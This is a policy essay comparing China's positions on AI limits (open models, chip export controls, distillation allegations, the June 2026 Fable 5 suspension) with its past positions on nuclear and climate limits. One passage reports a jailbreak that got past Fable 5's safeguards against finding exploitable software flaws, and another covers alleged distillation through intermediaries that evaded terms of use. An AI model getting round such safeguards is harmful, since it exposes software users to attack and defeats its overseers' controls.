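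Open models also give China something to offer developing countries. Gomes cites a count that found only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, and only 30 where those centres have AI chips. Governments elsewhere can't train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller open one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that V4 was also at least four times cheaper than its American competitors.

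This offer supports China's claim to stand for development rights. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson argued that even distillation helps to close development gaps and benefits developing countries, according to the full statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). When Beijing resists a limit on open models, it can now say, with some truth, that it is protecting other people's access as well as its own companies.

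### Did American controls create the open ecosystem?

Jin and colleagues looked for a link between American policy and Chinese interest in open models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that other programmers make to work on. They studied four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, and the tighter rules of October 2023 and December 2024. For each event, they compared the number of forks in each surrounding week with the number in the week just before the event. They did this separately for China and the United States, and for language-model projects and other projects.

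Across the four events, Chinese forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week and American forks by 0.012, a difference of about thirteen forks a week for every hundred projects. The gap was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power. Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research shifted towards efficiency after 2022, with relatively more papers on compressing models and running them on modest hardware.

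The study's design leaves considerable doubt about cause. Jin and colleagues inferred each programmer's location from the time of day, counting every fork made up to hour 17 as Chinese and every later one as American. If those hours follow Universal Time, as GitHub's public records do, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The baseline week for the October 2022 controls also fell during China's National Day holiday, when programmers there were presumably less active, so some rise afterwards was likely anyway. Jin and colleagues separately compare language-model projects with others, which should remove much of this effect, but the 0.131 figure does not include that comparison. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rules, so programmers may have been reacting to the model rather than to the rules.

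The CHIPS Act is also an odd example of containment, since it mainly subsidised chip factories in America. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open source before the October 2022 export controls, so the controls may have strengthened a policy Beijing already had.

All four events came before R1, so the study can't show what R1 changed. But it makes it plausible that Chinese developers value open models partly because no foreign government can cut off a model already on their own machines. If so, a limit on open releases would remove that protection, and Beijing would have good reason to ask for an end to chip controls first.

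### The distillation dispute

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew. If they are right, DeepSeek got around the chip controls partly by learning from models that American companies had trained on better chips. R1 would then show that denying chips isn't enough while Chinese companies can still use other developers' models, and Washington would have a reason to deny access to those models too.

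Chinese officials have not given one clear reply. The Commerce Ministry called the charge of industrial-scale distillation baseless, but defended distillation as normal practice and said American companies distil Chinese models too. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and credited China's advances to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Global Times complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

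Much of the disagreement is about access. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object that Chinese companies used it to extract restricted capabilities, going through a grey market of intermediaries to evade American companies' geographic restrictions and terms of use. The Commerce Ministry considers the geographic restrictions unfair, so intermediaries that Washington sees as accessories to theft can look in Beijing like a way around an unjust embargo.

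American officials then helped confirm the containment reading by describing China's progress as the harm. Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warned of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". On the day the advisory came out, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The agencies also had security reasons, including fear of stronger Chinese cyberattacks. But officials who call the closing of the gap a threat concede much of Beijing's case about American motives, and they are more likely to talk this way when the gap is small.

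### The June suspension

The American order of 12 June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a different purpose. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that hackers could use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security, and the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

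An American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal could, but the US government chose a remedy based on nationality. It let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 a week before lifting the export controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5 and "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

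The order was aimed at all foreigners, including allies, so it is weak evidence of a plan against China in particular. It better supports a narrower Chinese worry that Washington will use safety measures to deny others access to AI. The order limited the release of advanced AI for a stated safety reason, and the government restored access to Americans first. Chinese officials had already tried and failed to get access to the earlier Mythos Preview, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). A negotiator who remembered both episodes would want to know who decides which models are too dangerous to share.

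Chinese companies benefited in the meantime. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced that it would make its most advanced model open. Its co-founder Jie Tang wrote that "Science should be global" and timed the launch for 5:21, apparently a joke about the minute Anthropic received the order. Thorbecke, in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, calls the affair a free advertisement for Chinese models, whose makers could now claim they were reliable as well as cheap. The order helped Chinese companies even though, in her view, their models had been falling further behind American ones that year.

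### China's own controls

Beijing also restricts outflows. At the end of 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that Chinese engineers had founded and later moved to Singapore. By May 2026 Beijing had blocked the sale, The Standard reported. Beijing applied its restrictions to Manus despite the move, much as the June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff even though they worked in San Francisco.

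An earlier sign came in August 2020, when China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports while Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Another came in early 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The newspaper described this as guidance, not a formal ban.

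Beijing's public policy, however, favors releasing model weights. Xi called in July 2026 for countries to encourage open-source development, and some companies that keep a model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, may simply want to sell access to it. Guarding companies and researchers is consistent with giving weights away, because published weights attract foreign users to an existing model while the knowledge needed to build the next one stays with the people who made it.

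These controls weaken any claim that China objects on principle to denying others technology. In its official texts, China objects to "malicious" disruption and asks for the free flow of "non-sensitive" resources, which stops short of opposing all denial. Beijing objects to other countries denying it technology, but reserves the right to decide what is too sensitive to share. That position is common among countries with technology worth protecting, including the United States.

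By blocking the sale of Manus, Beijing also showed that it will override an AI company's commercial interests, which enforcing a cap would require. But the decision protected a Chinese advantage and didn't slow development, so it doesn't move China up the four-step scale. A decision to keep the most capable weights in China would matter more. Beijing might do that for secrecy and disappoint the countries that rely on Chinese models, but it would then have much less to lose from an international limit on open releases.

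## How did rising powers' positions on nuclear limits shift?

In July 1963 the Chinese government denounced a treaty against nuclear tests as a fraud, and in September 1996 it signed a stricter one. In between, China built a nuclear arsenal and accepted most of the rules it had attacked, but it has never agreed to limit how many warheads it owns. Chinese leaders once talked about nuclear limits much as the Global Times now talks about an AI slowdown.

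### From "fraud" to signature

On 25 July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. China was fifteen months from its first test, which it would carry out in the atmosphere. Moscow had cancelled its promise of help four years before the treaty.

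Beijing replied on 31 July by calling for the total destruction of nuclear weapons and a conference of heads of government to discuss it, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Under the proposal, printed in Peking Review (1963), every country would promise not to use, export, import, manufacture or test nuclear weapons. Taiwan Today, a publication of the rival government in Taipei, quoted harsher passages in which Beijing called the treaty a "dirty fraud" because it separated ending tests from abolishing the weapons, and so allowed three powers to keep making and stockpiling them. Peking Radio called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot", according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

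This containment framing was partly true. The three governments wanted to keep China from getting the bomb, as Wu recalls, although the State Department denied colluding with Moscow to do so.

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. The Chinese government (1964) said that American threats had "forced" it to test, called self-defence "the inalienable right of every sovereign state" and repeated its attack on the 1963 treaty. The British government said that no foreseeable Chinese capability could significantly affect the balance of military power, according to NZPA-Reuter's *British Not Concerned*.

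China was just as hostile to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Chinese statements presented it as a scheme by Washington and Moscow to protect their nuclear monopoly. In 1971 China was still asking for a world summit to discuss a total ban on nuclear weapons, according to The Nanjinger.

China first moved towards the existing rules on 1 January 1984, when it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert material to weapons. China wanted to buy foreign reactors, and the sellers sought assurances. That month, Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House that China did not practise proliferation or help others to do so. Membership did not limit China's arsenal, because the agency does not require nuclear-armed members to open their weapons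 plants.

China joined the NPT on 9 March 1992. It endorsed the treaty's aims, which include non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful cooperation, and described non-proliferation as a step towards the total prohibition of nuclear weapons.

China's last step, accepting a test ban, took longer. The Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) announced that China had conducted a nuclear test on 8 June and, in the next sentence, declared support for banning all tests. China tested once more on 29 July and suspended testing the next day. The government said it was responding to the many countries without nuclear weapons and taking a practical step towards disarmament. It also said that, after more than thirty years, China had an effective nuclear force for self-defence, according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*. On 24 September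 China became the second country to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, after the United States, as its Foreign Ministry still points out.

The table lists these steps alongside the size of the arsenals. The American numbers come from totals that the US government has declassified, and the Chinese numbers are outside estimates. All the numbers are rounded.

| Year | What China did | Reason it gave | Chinese warheads | American warheads |
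|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty | It protected a monopoly and left existing weapons alone | 0 | 28,000 |
| 1964 | Tested its first device | American nuclear threats | 1 | 29,000 |
| 1968 | Rejected the NPT | It preserved the superpowers' monopoly | A few dozen | 30,000 |
| 1984 | Joined the International Atomic Energy Agency | Cooperation on civil nuclear power | 200 | 23,000 |
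| 1992 | Joined the NPT | Non-proliferation as a step to disarmament | 230 | 14,000 |
| 1996 | Signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Demands of non-nuclear states; progress towards disarmament | 230 | 11,000 |

The Soviet Union had about 4,000 warheads in 1963 and overtook the United States in the late 1970s.

In 1963 Beijing complained that a test ban left existing nuclear weapons in place. The 1996 treaty did too, but by then China had about 230 of its own, and its government called an end to testing "an important step towards nuclear disarmament" in a statement that the IAEA circulated. China's preferred goal was total prohibition in both years, but its opinion of a partial measure had changed. The obvious difference in its circumstances was that it now had a working deterrent.

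### What the rules asked of China

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified by a little over two years, but India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up the bomb. The treaty that Beijing had attacked as a monopoly therefore made China one of five states with privileged status. As a member, China promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help others acquire nuclear weapons, but it accepted no limit on the number or quality of its own.

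Beijing has since used the treaty against a rival. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that an unnamed state was accumulating plutonium without a credible civilian use and openly advocating nuclear weapons. He almost certainly meant Japan, since he referred to the "Three Non-Nuclear Principles", which the Japanese parliament adopted in 1971. Li also insisted that non-proliferation must not undermine developing countries' right to peaceful nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). China can thus defend a rule that constrains Japan while still supporting development rights.

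When China joined the NPT, the United States had about sixty times as many warheads, so numerical parity can't have been China's condition for joining. China needed a weapon before the treaty's cut-off date and a rule that left it free to build more.

The test ban required a real sacrifice from China because it preserved the Americans' large lead in test data. Chinese negotiators held out until June 1996 for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, and they resisted making it easy for other states to demand an inspection. The final text requires 30 votes from a 51-member council to approve an inspection.

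Neither China nor the United States has ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, which can't enter into force without them. Washington also disputes whether China has complied with it. Two senior State Department officials alleged in February 2026 that China had conducted a test, according to Liang, Kimball and Flatoff in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Beijing has begun to defend the ban publicly. A year after Trump ordered American testing to resume, Li said that the international consensus behind the ban "must not be challenged".

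### Why did China change?

In his 1996 survey of Chinese arms control, Johnston leaned towards adaptation rather than learning. In *Social States* (2008), he gave more weight to China's concern for its image. Chinese diplomats had spent years in Geneva among people who judged states partly by their attitude to disarmament, and they did not want China to be the country that wrecked a treaty nearly everyone else supported. The test ban is his strongest example, because the military argument for signing was weak and the developing countries whose respect Beijing wanted were strongly in favour.

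The order of events also makes it plausible that China joined the NPT out of concern for its image. Western governments isolated China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In June 1991, France announced that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it. China announced its own decision to join two months later.

But China kept testing despite concern for its image, which suggests that reputation was not its main consideration. It tested on 15 May 1995, four days after the NPT's members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and again that August, when Japan froze most of its grant aid in protest. In total, China tested nine times between joining the NPT and signing the test ban.

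Evan Medeiros, an American scholar of Chinese foreign policy, gives Washington more of the credit in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007). He describes years of sanctions, incentives and bargaining over what China sold abroad. In 1997, for example, China promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and in return Washington cleared the way for American companies to sell China reactors. Medeiros is persuasive about exports, where the United States had something to offer and China could give up a customer without weakening its own defences. His account explains the end of testing less well, since China went ahead with its October 1993 test after Bill Clinton asked it to cancel.

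A better explanation for the timing is that China waited until it had developed the weapons it needed. In 1986 two of its leading weapons designers, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, warned the leadership that the superpowers might soon agree to stop testing, and advised it to speed up China's programme first. In October 1993 Beijing said it wanted a test-ban treaty by 1996. It then carried out six more tests, which are widely thought to have proved smaller warheads for its new missiles. By July 1996 it could describe its nuclear force as effective.

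Concern for its standing and technical capability therefore probably explain different parts of China's decision. Without some concern for standing, it is hard to explain why China signed a treaty that left it permanently behind in test data, but that concern alone doesn't easily explain why it signed when its designers had what they most needed. China's defence of the ban thirty years later is modest evidence of learning, since a return to testing would arguably help Chinese designers more than American ones, but this evidence disappears if the American allegation is true.

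The 1986 advice is troubling for anyone who wants to announce an AI limit years in advance, because China's weapons scientists treated the prospect of a ban as a deadline.

### The limit China still refuses

Beijing has treated numerical limits differently. In 1982 Foreign Minister Huang Hua told the UN that if the superpowers stopped testing and producing nuclear weapons and cut their stockpiles by half, China would be ready to join in reductions. By the late 1980s, as the superpowers began to negotiate real cuts, Chinese officials had replaced the 50 percent figure with a demand for "drastic" reductions. The United States has since reduced its stockpile by more than 80 percent, but Beijing still says it is too early for China to join.

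Since 2019 China has rejected Trump's proposal for three-way talks with Russia and has instead suggested that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but added that everyone knew this would not happen. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated at the time that China had 320 warheads and the United States had 5,800.

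Fu's offer formally reaches the third step of the scale, accepting limits if certain conditions are met. But he himself said nobody would meet his condition, so in practice the offer is a refusal.

China expanded its arsenal quickly after that. Messmer (2026), in a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, reports an estimate that it doubled between 2020 and 2025. China and the United States held one round of arms control talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended them in 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing's description of its policy hardly changed. A Defence Ministry spokesman responded to a SIPRI report on the build-up in June 2026 by saying that China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security", according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026).

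New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Dawn's *US urges new 'three-way nuclear deal' with Russia and China* (2026) reports that the next day Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said any successor must include China. Beijing's envoy in Geneva, Shen Jian, replied that this was "not fair, reasonable or realistic", according to Space War. Secretary of State Marco Rubio treated an end to "unilateral restraint" as a precondition for serious arms control, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026).

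On 16 October Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning went a little further than Shen, calling China's participation in disarmament talks "unfair, unreasonable and impossible". Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应无核化* (2026) ("China responds on denuclearisation") includes the qualifier 现阶段 ("at the present stage"), which leaves open a later change of position, as Chinese officials have done for more than forty years.

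Estimates of the arsenals depend on whether they include retired warheads that are waiting for dismantlement:

| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads, January 2026 (SIPRI) | 620 | 5,042 | 5,420 |
| Stockpiles for military use, November 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations) | 600 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* relays the SIPRI estimates. The other estimates come from a Polish analysis, Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) projects that China will reach 1,000 warheads by 2030.

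A narrower gap with the United States has not made China readier to accept nuclear limits in general. The American stockpile is now about six times China's, compared with sixty times in 1992, yet China is harder to persuade now than it was then. In 1992 Washington wanted China to join the NPT, which let its arsenal grow. Washington now wants a numerical cap, which would stop that growth while it is fast.

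Portal Obronny gives a further reason why Beijing resists. If China intends never to strike first, enough of its weapons must survive an attack for it to strike back, and a small force survives partly because the enemy doesn't know where everything is. Inspections and data exchanges would help an attacker find it. On this argument, China's objection to verification follows from its doctrine, and a more generous offer would not remove it. That may be too strong, since a larger arsenal could survive an attack even with more openness, and China's is growing. Britain and France, which also have a few hundred warheads each, have never accepted a negotiated cap alongside the superpowers either, so some of Beijing's reluctance comes from being a smaller nuclear power and has little to do with containment.

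### The Shenzhen summit

Putin proposed a three-way summit to Trump in an October phone call, according to WGCU's *Trump, Xi and Putin meet as global alliances hang in the balance* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the leaders of their countries had met as a group. In their declaration, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and made no commitment on arsenals.

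The sources disagree about whether Xi softened China's position. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, writes that China still insists on deep American and Russian cuts first. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left this condition out. Both can be right, because Li had repeated the demand only a month before, and a host who wants a friendly summit has good reason not to raise it, so the omission alone is weak evidence of a new policy.

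That morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he would reduce his own arsenal "by 2,000 weapons". Taken literally, that cut would leave the United States with a stockpile of about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times the size of China's. It would be a much smaller demand than Fu's, and small enough to bargain over. But this is Trump's account of a private exchange, and no Chinese official has made the offer in public.

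The agreement to talk is a small step up the scale, from rejecting limits to accepting risk talks. China had previously refused three-way talks, although it had discussed nuclear risks among the five recognised powers. Xi also proposed channels for managing crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The declaration doesn't mention them, according to a Responsible Statecraft analysis summarised in Arabic in Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟*. The US–China AI dialogue that Bessent announced that month covers similar ground, namely incident warnings and model testing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

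The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests three steps China might agree to next. China, the United States and Russia could warn one another before missile launches, as China did voluntarily for two tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. They could also open round-the-clock crisis centres. Much more ambitiously, each could promise to stay within the old New START limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would be unlikely to reach that number even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. The limit might appeal to Beijing for the same reason the NPT did, because China could join without giving up anything it was about to build.

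### The Soviet Union did much the same

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. It would inspect every country and punish violators, and no state could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs, about nine at the time, once the system was running.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed Baruch's order by proposing that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. Soviet officials thought Baruch's order would keep them from building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs, along with the knowledge of how to make more. China responded to the test ban in a similar way seventeen years later. In both cases the country that was behind answered a partial limit by demanding abolition,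 which would have required its rivals to give up weapons it did not yet have.

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949 and accepted its first numerical limits in 1972. In SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their launchers for long-range missiles. The Americans had 1,054 on land and 656 at sea, and the Soviets had about 1,600 and 740. A companion treaty strictly limited missile defences. The two countries had parity only by some measures, since the Americans still had more bombers and roughly twice as many strategic warheads, but neither could stop the other from destroying it.

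The Soviet Union, which had rejected nuclear limits in 1946, began accepting some before it caught up with the United States. It signed the test ban in 1963, when the Americans had about seven times as many warheads, and the NPT in 1968. These treaties either left its build-up alone or hindered countries such as China and West Germany. It did not accept a cap until SALT I in 1972, nine years after the test ban. China has so far also accepted rules of this kind but no cap, and the American stockpile is now about seven times the size of China's, as it was with the Soviet stockpile in 1963.

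Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and China may never build its nuclear arsenal to parity. But if it is following the Soviet path, it would become interested in a cap only after several more years of building.

### Does this carry over to AI?

An AI treaty could copy the NPT's use of a cut-off date. For example, countries whose companies had trained a model above a certain size before the end of 2026 would count as recognised AI powers, and all other countries would promise not to train one. China would qualify as an AI power. Judging by its accession to the NPT in 1992, it might eventually defend such a rule, although it would have to explain the rule to the members of WAICO.

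The completed capability that seems to explain why China stopped nuclear testing in 1996 may have no equivalent in AI. A warhead that could destroy a city then can still destroy one today, however many tests the United States had run, so China could decide that it had enough. But an AI model from 2024 is already far behind the frontier, and nobody has identified a level of capability at which a country could ignore its rival's next model. If there is an equivalent, it might be the ability to defend against whatever the other side's models can do, and no government can be sure it has that.

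AI is also harder to limit by counting hardware. SALT I limited missile silos and submarine tubes because satellites could see them. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries added more, and their arsenals grew enormously under the freeze. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to silos, and Scher and colleagues propose counting them. But better training methods would get more capability from the same chips, much as multiple warheads got more from each missile. Moonshot has already come close to matching Grok 4 with far less computing power. A hardware limit would therefore have to be lowered every year to keep its effect, and each reduction would reopen the argument over whether one country was holding back the other.

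A test ban is also easier to verify than a limit on AI training, because nuclear explosions shake the ground and seismic stations around the world monitor for them. Even so, the United States and China are arguing about whether China tested. A training run produces no such signal. Electricity use may reveal that a large run is under way, but not what the company is training.

The last difference is that governments own every nuclear warhead and have no customers for them, whereas companies own the best AI models, earn money from them and employ people who can leave. A cap would take revenue from Moonshot or DeepSeek, and Beijing would have to impose it on them as well as agree on it with Washington. There is some reason to think Beijing could do so, because it eventually told its nuclear weapons laboratories to stop testing. But those laboratories belonged to the state, and they had ten years'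 notice.

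## How did rising powers' positions on climate limits shift?

Limits on emissions cost companies money, as a cap on AI would, so in that respect climate policy is a closer precedent than limits on warheads. In December 1997 China and other developing countries refused even voluntary limits on their emissions, but in September 2025 Xi Jinping promised to cut China's emissions. Over those years China's share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions grew from about a seventh to almost a third. China still negotiates as a developing country and accepts no duty to pay for other countries' climate action.

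### From refusal to a number

Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, and China ratified it the next year. One of the convention's principles is "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning every country must help but some must do more. China became a forceful advocate of this principle, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, and also pressed rich countries for money and technology.

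At Kyoto in 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. American negotiators wanted "meaningful participation" from the larger developing countries and suggested targets for them that would have allowed some growth in emissions. China's lead negotiator complained that people in rich countries rode two to a car but wanted the Chinese to give up riding buses. According to IISD's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), a research institute's record of the talks, developing countries turned down even voluntary commitments because they linked emissions with development, their highest priority.

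Chinese officials made much the same argument for the next decade. Sun Guoshun of the Foreign Ministry said in 2005 that it was unfair to expect China and India to ask their poor to use less energy, the Sun Journal reported. *Exploring China's Position on International Climate Change Policy* (2011) lists Beijing's grounds for refusing limits as low emissions per person, little historical responsibility, and a lack of money and technology. This is the development-rights claim that China now makes about AI. It didn't depend on the motives of those proposing limits, since Chinese officials expected limits to slow growth whoever proposed them.

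By 2009 China was the world's largest emitter. Before that year's climate conference in Copenhagen, it made its first international pledge to limit carbon dioxide, promising to cut its carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of GDP, by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. China could accept this target without capping its growth, because total emissions can still rise as intensity falls if GDP grows enough. For example, if GDP triples while intensity falls by 45 percent, emissions rise to 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 times their old level.

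Copenhagen produced no binding treaty, and China took a good share of the blame. *In climate talks West would redefine rich and poor* (Max, 2011) reported that Western governments still wanted to drop the division between industrial and developing countries and get China to accept legally binding curbs. Xie Zhenhua, China's chief negotiator, responded with five conditions for taking on pledges after 2020, according to the environmental group Bellona. They included a further round of cuts by rich countries under the Kyoto Protocol and delivery of the climate money those countries had promised. On the four-step scale, China was now accepting limits conditionally.

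China went further in November 2014, when Xi and Barack Obama announced targets together. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and the United States would cut its greenhouse gases by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014). The two countries produced over a third of the world's greenhouse gases. Their announcement helped lead to the Paris Agreement of December 2015, under which each country sets its own target.

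| Year | What China accepted | Share of world CO₂ emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A general duty to act, with no number | 12% |
| 1997 | No limit under the Kyoto Protocol | 14% |
| 2009 | By 2020: carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005; 15% of energy from non-fossil sources | 25% |
| 2014–15 | CO₂ peak around 2030. By 2030: carbon intensity 60–65% below 2005; about 20% non-fossil energy | 28% |
| 2020 | CO₂ peak before 2030; carbon neutrality before 2060. By 2030: carbon intensity more than 65% below 2005; about 25% non-fossil energy; 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power | 31% |
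| 2025 | By 2035: all greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak; over 30% non-fossil energy; 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar power | 32% |

The shares are rounded estimates for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry. China's share of all greenhouse gases is a little lower, at around 29 percent according to the Energy Institute.

The 2035 target is China's first "absolute" one, meaning it limits total emissions however fast the economy grows. But experts told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* that it falls "far short" of what the Paris temperature goals require. China will measure the cut from its peak emissions, but it hasn't specified the year or level of that peak. If emissions grew by another 5 percent before peaking, the 2035 limit would also rise by 5 percent.

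Beijing tends to promise less than it expects to deliver, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Latest Climate Pledges Fall Short* points out. In 2015 it pledged to get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. It had reached 19.8 percent by 2024, according to UNEP's *China's 2035 Nationally Determined Contribution Report*. China's pledges are therefore better evidence of what its government thinks will happen anyway than of what it would give up to limit emissions.

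### Status and money

China accepted all these numbers without giving up its developing-country status. The 2014 announcement refers to differentiated responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances", and the two presidents set different kinds of target, a cut in American emissions and a peak in Chinese emissions. China made a concession in 2018, when governments met in Katowice, Poland, to write the detailed rules for the Paris Agreement, by accepting common standards for reporting and checking emissions, with some flexibility for developing countries. Chinese negotiators can evidently agree to outside scrutiny of national statistics, although that is far less intrusive than letting inspectors into a data centre.

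They have been much firmer about money. Before the 2024 climate conference in Baku, where governments were to set a new finance goal, the Chinese official Xia Yingxian said that developed countries should take the lead, meet their existing promises first and supply the core of the money from public funds. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang then announced that China had "provided and mobilised" over 177 billion yuan ($24.5 billion) since 2016 for other developing countries' climate projects. This wording mattered because, according to Dialogue Earth's *Will China lead on global climate finance within a shifting world order?* (2025), Chinese officials had always called such spending "South-South cooperation", and Ding was the first to use the terms that UN negotiators apply to rich countries. The earlier official figure was 1.2 billion yuan, for climate aid alone. Ding's was almost 150 times larger,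 presumably because it included investments by China's development banks.

Ding's total averages roughly $3 billion a year. Developed countries provided and mobilised $136.7 billion in 2024, according to Business Standard's *COP31 opens with climate finance clash as rich, developing nations spar*, though the two totals may not count the same things. In Baku, governments agreed that developed countries would take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Ding used the donors' language, but China has no obligation to contribute because it is officially a developing country, as Dialogue Earth's *What is China's contribution to climate finance?* notes.

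China gave a similar answer at the next conference, in Belém, when Brazil asked for contributions to a fund for tropical forests. Chinese negotiators supported the fund in principle but cited differentiated responsibilities as a reason not to commit, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 13 November 2025* (2025).

In March 2026 Beijing adopted a five-year plan that promised for the first time to "actively participate in and lead global climate governance", a phrase quoted in The Guardian's *John Kerry* (2026). That November, at the COP31 conference in Antalya, Turkey, Vice President Han Zheng made voluntary offers of wider access to China's AI weather-warning system and more solar cooperation with Africa, according to Yeni Şafak's *China urges greater support for developing nations at Antalya COP31*. Ma Jun, a Chinese environmentalist, said in Global Times' *COP31 draft sidesteps fossil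 fuels as climate finance divides persist* (2026) that nobody should confuse such contributions with developed countries' finance obligations. The newspaper's editorial the next day, *With its own climate governance arrears unpaid* (2026), rejected the idea that China should "pick up the tab".

COP31 ended without an overall agreement after the European Union and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that didn't explicitly mention fossil fuels (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). A Chinese delegate said his country was willing to support the draft despite some concerns, to send a positive signal about cooperation (ABC Color, *China, dispuesta a apoyar el borrador de la COP31*, 2026). Supporting this draft was an easy compromise for China. A year earlier, China had treated any new obligation to phase out fossil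 fuels as a red line (Hurley, Ainger and colleagues, *COP30 wrap*, 2025).

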